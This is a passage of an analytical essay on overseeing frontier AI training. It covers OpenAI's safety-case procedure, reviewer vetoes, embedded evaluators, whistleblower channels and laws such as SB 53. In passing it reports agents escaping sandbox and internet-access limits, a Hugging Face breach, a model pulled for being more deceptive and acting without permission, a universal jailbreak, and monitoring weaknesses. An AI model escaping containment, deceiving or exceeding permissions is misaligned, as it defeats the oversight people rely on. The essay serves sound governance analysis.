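Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star".

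The fullest description of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The safety case explains how the team trained the model to behave, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors watch it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
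3. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The best feature of this procedure is that it makes those who want to proceed prove that it is safe. Under a safety case, Thiokol's managers would have had to show that Challenger's seals would work in the cold, and they had no test that showed this. A dissent report would also have put Boisjoly's objection in the file sent to senior decision-makers, even after his managers had overruled him.

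A veto for each reviewer is much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose, for example, each of three reviewers independently recognises half of all dangerous runs and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must object | 50% | 0.7% |
| Any one can veto | 87.5% | 14.3% |

The veto catches far more problems but also raises more false alarms. The 87.5% figure assumes that the three reviewers judge independently, but all of them are senior staff at a company that wants its model finished. If they tend to miss the same things, the figure falls towards 50%.

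A safety case would have helped less with the 737 MAX, because Boeing would have written it and could have left out the extension of MCAS, unless whoever wrote the dissent report had seen the design. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this problem by requiring that auditors get enough access to verify the safety case. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also see the case.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The attack on Hugging Face came from tests, so the guidelines might not have applied to it. They would have applied in late May, when agents in training runs bypassed limits on internet access. If the team that noticed had reported it, the argument about containment would have failed and the runs should have paused.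 An earlier and broader research proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), held that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment.

By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but no outsider has confirmed how closely it follows the September procedure. The company admits that its cases cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, safety documents can rest on a bad assumption, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds.

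Review can also become a formality, like the paperwork for Challenger's last flight. A sign that reviewers take it seriously is that they sometimes block a release. In September, OpenAI dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision is evidence that OpenAI takes review seriously, but it would be stronger evidence if releasing the model had been in the company's commercial interest. Altman explained that the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

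### The cost of waiting alone

Companies object that a developer who stops for a review loses ground to those who don't. OpenAI made this argument in a post summarised, with AI assistance, in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed shared thresholds that no developer could cross without first showing that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal did not specify the exact threshold, and in December it was not binding on any developer. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

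The objection has some merit. In the earlier formula, a rival's gain adds to *C*, the loss from waiting, and a rule that stops everyone removes most of that increase. But a company's lost lead is not the same as a loss to the public, and the company is in a poor position to tell the difference.

The argument against a short review is weak even on commercial grounds. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, Help Net Security reported. A week of review before OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July might have saved time.

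### Reports that do not go through the project

Every approval step depends on what reviewers know, and in most of the earlier cases their information came from the project under review. Internal auditors could provide another source. They work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that such auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that they add friction and that senior managers can compromise their independence.

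Schuett's research proposal binds no company. It fits the OpenAI case especially well, because an auditor who could read the Deployment Safety Board's decisions could have checked what Altman told OpenAI's directors about the GPT-4 features. At Google, an auditor who asked where Dragonfly's blacklist came from might have found the 265.com searches before a journalist did.

Auditors need records, and OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof logs of what agents do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documents and details of an agent's tools for investigators. These records would help to explain an agent's behaviour, but not why people let a test continue, which is the main gap in the public account of the Hugging Face breach. Dragonfly's leaders reportedly took no notes at important meetings, and a log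 of software activity would not have made up for the missing notes.

Direct access to the board helps only if the board can act on what it hears. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. That power did not help with a prototype that had no release date.

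OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general is supposed to strengthen the committee. It requires the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to give the committee proper staff and resources, and to appoint a director who does not also sit on the for-profit company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site hostile to the company, reports that the Foundation met the second condition in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. By its count, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors serve solely on the Foundation's board. The site cites a coalition that doubts whether a handful of part-time directors can do the committee's work. That doubt seems reasonable, since OpenAI's responders made their decisions in June and July within hours or days.

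Whistleblower channels let employees disclose facts that formal reports leave out. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, has protected some of these disclosures since January 2026. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible colleagues about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

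If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had used such a channel, the directors should have heard their complaint within a quarter. But even if the law had existed then, it would not have protected the people who exposed Dragonfly or the Indian test. They went to journalists, who are not among the recipients the law lists, and they were not warning of mass deaths or enormous damage.

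### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator gets information from inside a company without being part of the project. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Altman then pledged on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic was the first to deliver. By 15 October it had given six people from METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic is also encouraging employees to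 share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come mostly from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
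|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; staff contacts need approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
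| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

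An approved list of employees can easily leave out everyone who knows about a problem. If five of 100 employees know, a list of ten chosen at random has a 58% chance of including none of them. With 50 names, the chance is about 3%. A company that chose the names to avoid trouble could make the omission more likely, but it can also happen without any intent to harm. The FAA's training evaluators dealt with Boeing's Flight Technical Team, which at first did not know that engineers had extended MCAS. The lack of internal messages also matters because the best evidence of what Boeing's pilots knew came from a chat between two of them.

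Under another restriction, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which makes the rule less harsh, but readers would not learn what the employee had described.

The scope of the assessments is a bigger problem than the assessors' access. As thezvi observed, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo or METR might find a dangerous tendency in a model, but nobody has the job of asking why managers restarted a test. METR could ask that at Anthropic, where its remit includes the company's practices. Of all the voluntary measures, METR's role at Anthropic comes closest to that of the informed outsider NASA lacked before Challenger.

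Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what assessors examine. That is right about independence, but assessors with restricted access can still find problems. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI under escort from 21 July to 11 August, and they found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose on their own. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

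A company may also change a system after an evaluator has examined it. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours its experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a general method of getting around the safeguards. OpenAI reported fixing the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the model anyway, which it was free to do. The FAA's training group had likewise reviewed a version of MCAS that Boeing later changed. A rule requiring further review after any important change would have helped in both cases.

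### Leaks, fees and the choice of evaluator

Companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because information essential for judging a risk can also be valuable to a competitor. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. The risk of leaks justifies limiting what information leaves the building more than what reviewers may see inside it. In the pilot at OpenAI, the researchers read internal code on devices that never left the premises.

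Secret government AI projects need reviewers with security clearances, and the obvious models are the 1997 memorandum and the naval reactor reviews. The agreements with METR and the others are designed for work involving trade secrets, so a developer working on a classified project would need a separate arrangement.

Payment is a harder problem. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture. Goodfire is in a different position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

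Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare assessors' financial ties to AI companies with those of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that many assessors are small, so losing one client could threaten them, and that staff may hope for jobs at the companies they examine. As a better model, they cite a German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865. Its inspectors served the whole group and did not depend on any single owner. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fee, but the company would still decide which assessors get access.

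### Duties in law

In *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), the law firm Jenner & Block called SB 53 the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI models. Several other measures have followed it or exist alongside it.

| Measure | Who is bound | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents; send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
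| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025 |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI | Keep the nonprofit in control; staff and resource the safety committee | In force since October 2025 |
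| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Accept independent assessment of safety controls | Voluntary |

SB 53 is unusual in covering developers' internal use of their models, but it does not require approval for that use. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. OpenAI interprets this duty narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the EU, covers models that the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Agents that escape from a sandbox seem to fit that description, though OpenAI could argue about how severe the risk has to be.

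Reporting deadlines matter as much as scope. SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Responders found the takeover of OpenAI's server on 5 July. It is doubtful that this would have counted as a critical safety incident, because SB 53 is concerned with very serious harm. If it had, the report would have been due on 20 July under SB 53, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and on 8 July under New York's deadline, three days before the attack began. Even with the earlier report, an official would have needed staff to read it and some way to intervene.

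The main weakness of SB 53 is that developers write their own frameworks and no outsider has to check whether they follow them. Independent audits, which set Illinois's SB 315 apart, are the natural remedy. OpenAI itself wrote to California's governor after the breach to ask for independent audits and shutdown controls in SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. An audit could have tested whether the company's responders knew when to consult the Safety Advisory Group, if the auditor had examined practice as well as the written policy.

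The European rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a research prototype. Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets out when a model needs an independent assessment. If the rules had existed in 2022 and Microsoft had run its trial in Europe, they would have fitted GPT-4 better than the Hugging Face case.

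The White House accord has no legal force, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which OpenAI wrote that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. According to thezvi, the company did not mention Altman's September pledge in the same announcement. Altman had promised access like an employee's, which is a stronger commitment than the independent assessments the accord asks for. By citing the accord, a company can quietly drop the stronger commitment.

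California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach relies on older and more general law. Besides the unfair competition claim, the state argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking injunctions and any profits from the alleged misconduct. An injunction could require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, which none of the measures in the table clearly does. The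 state filed its claims in November, and a decision could take years.
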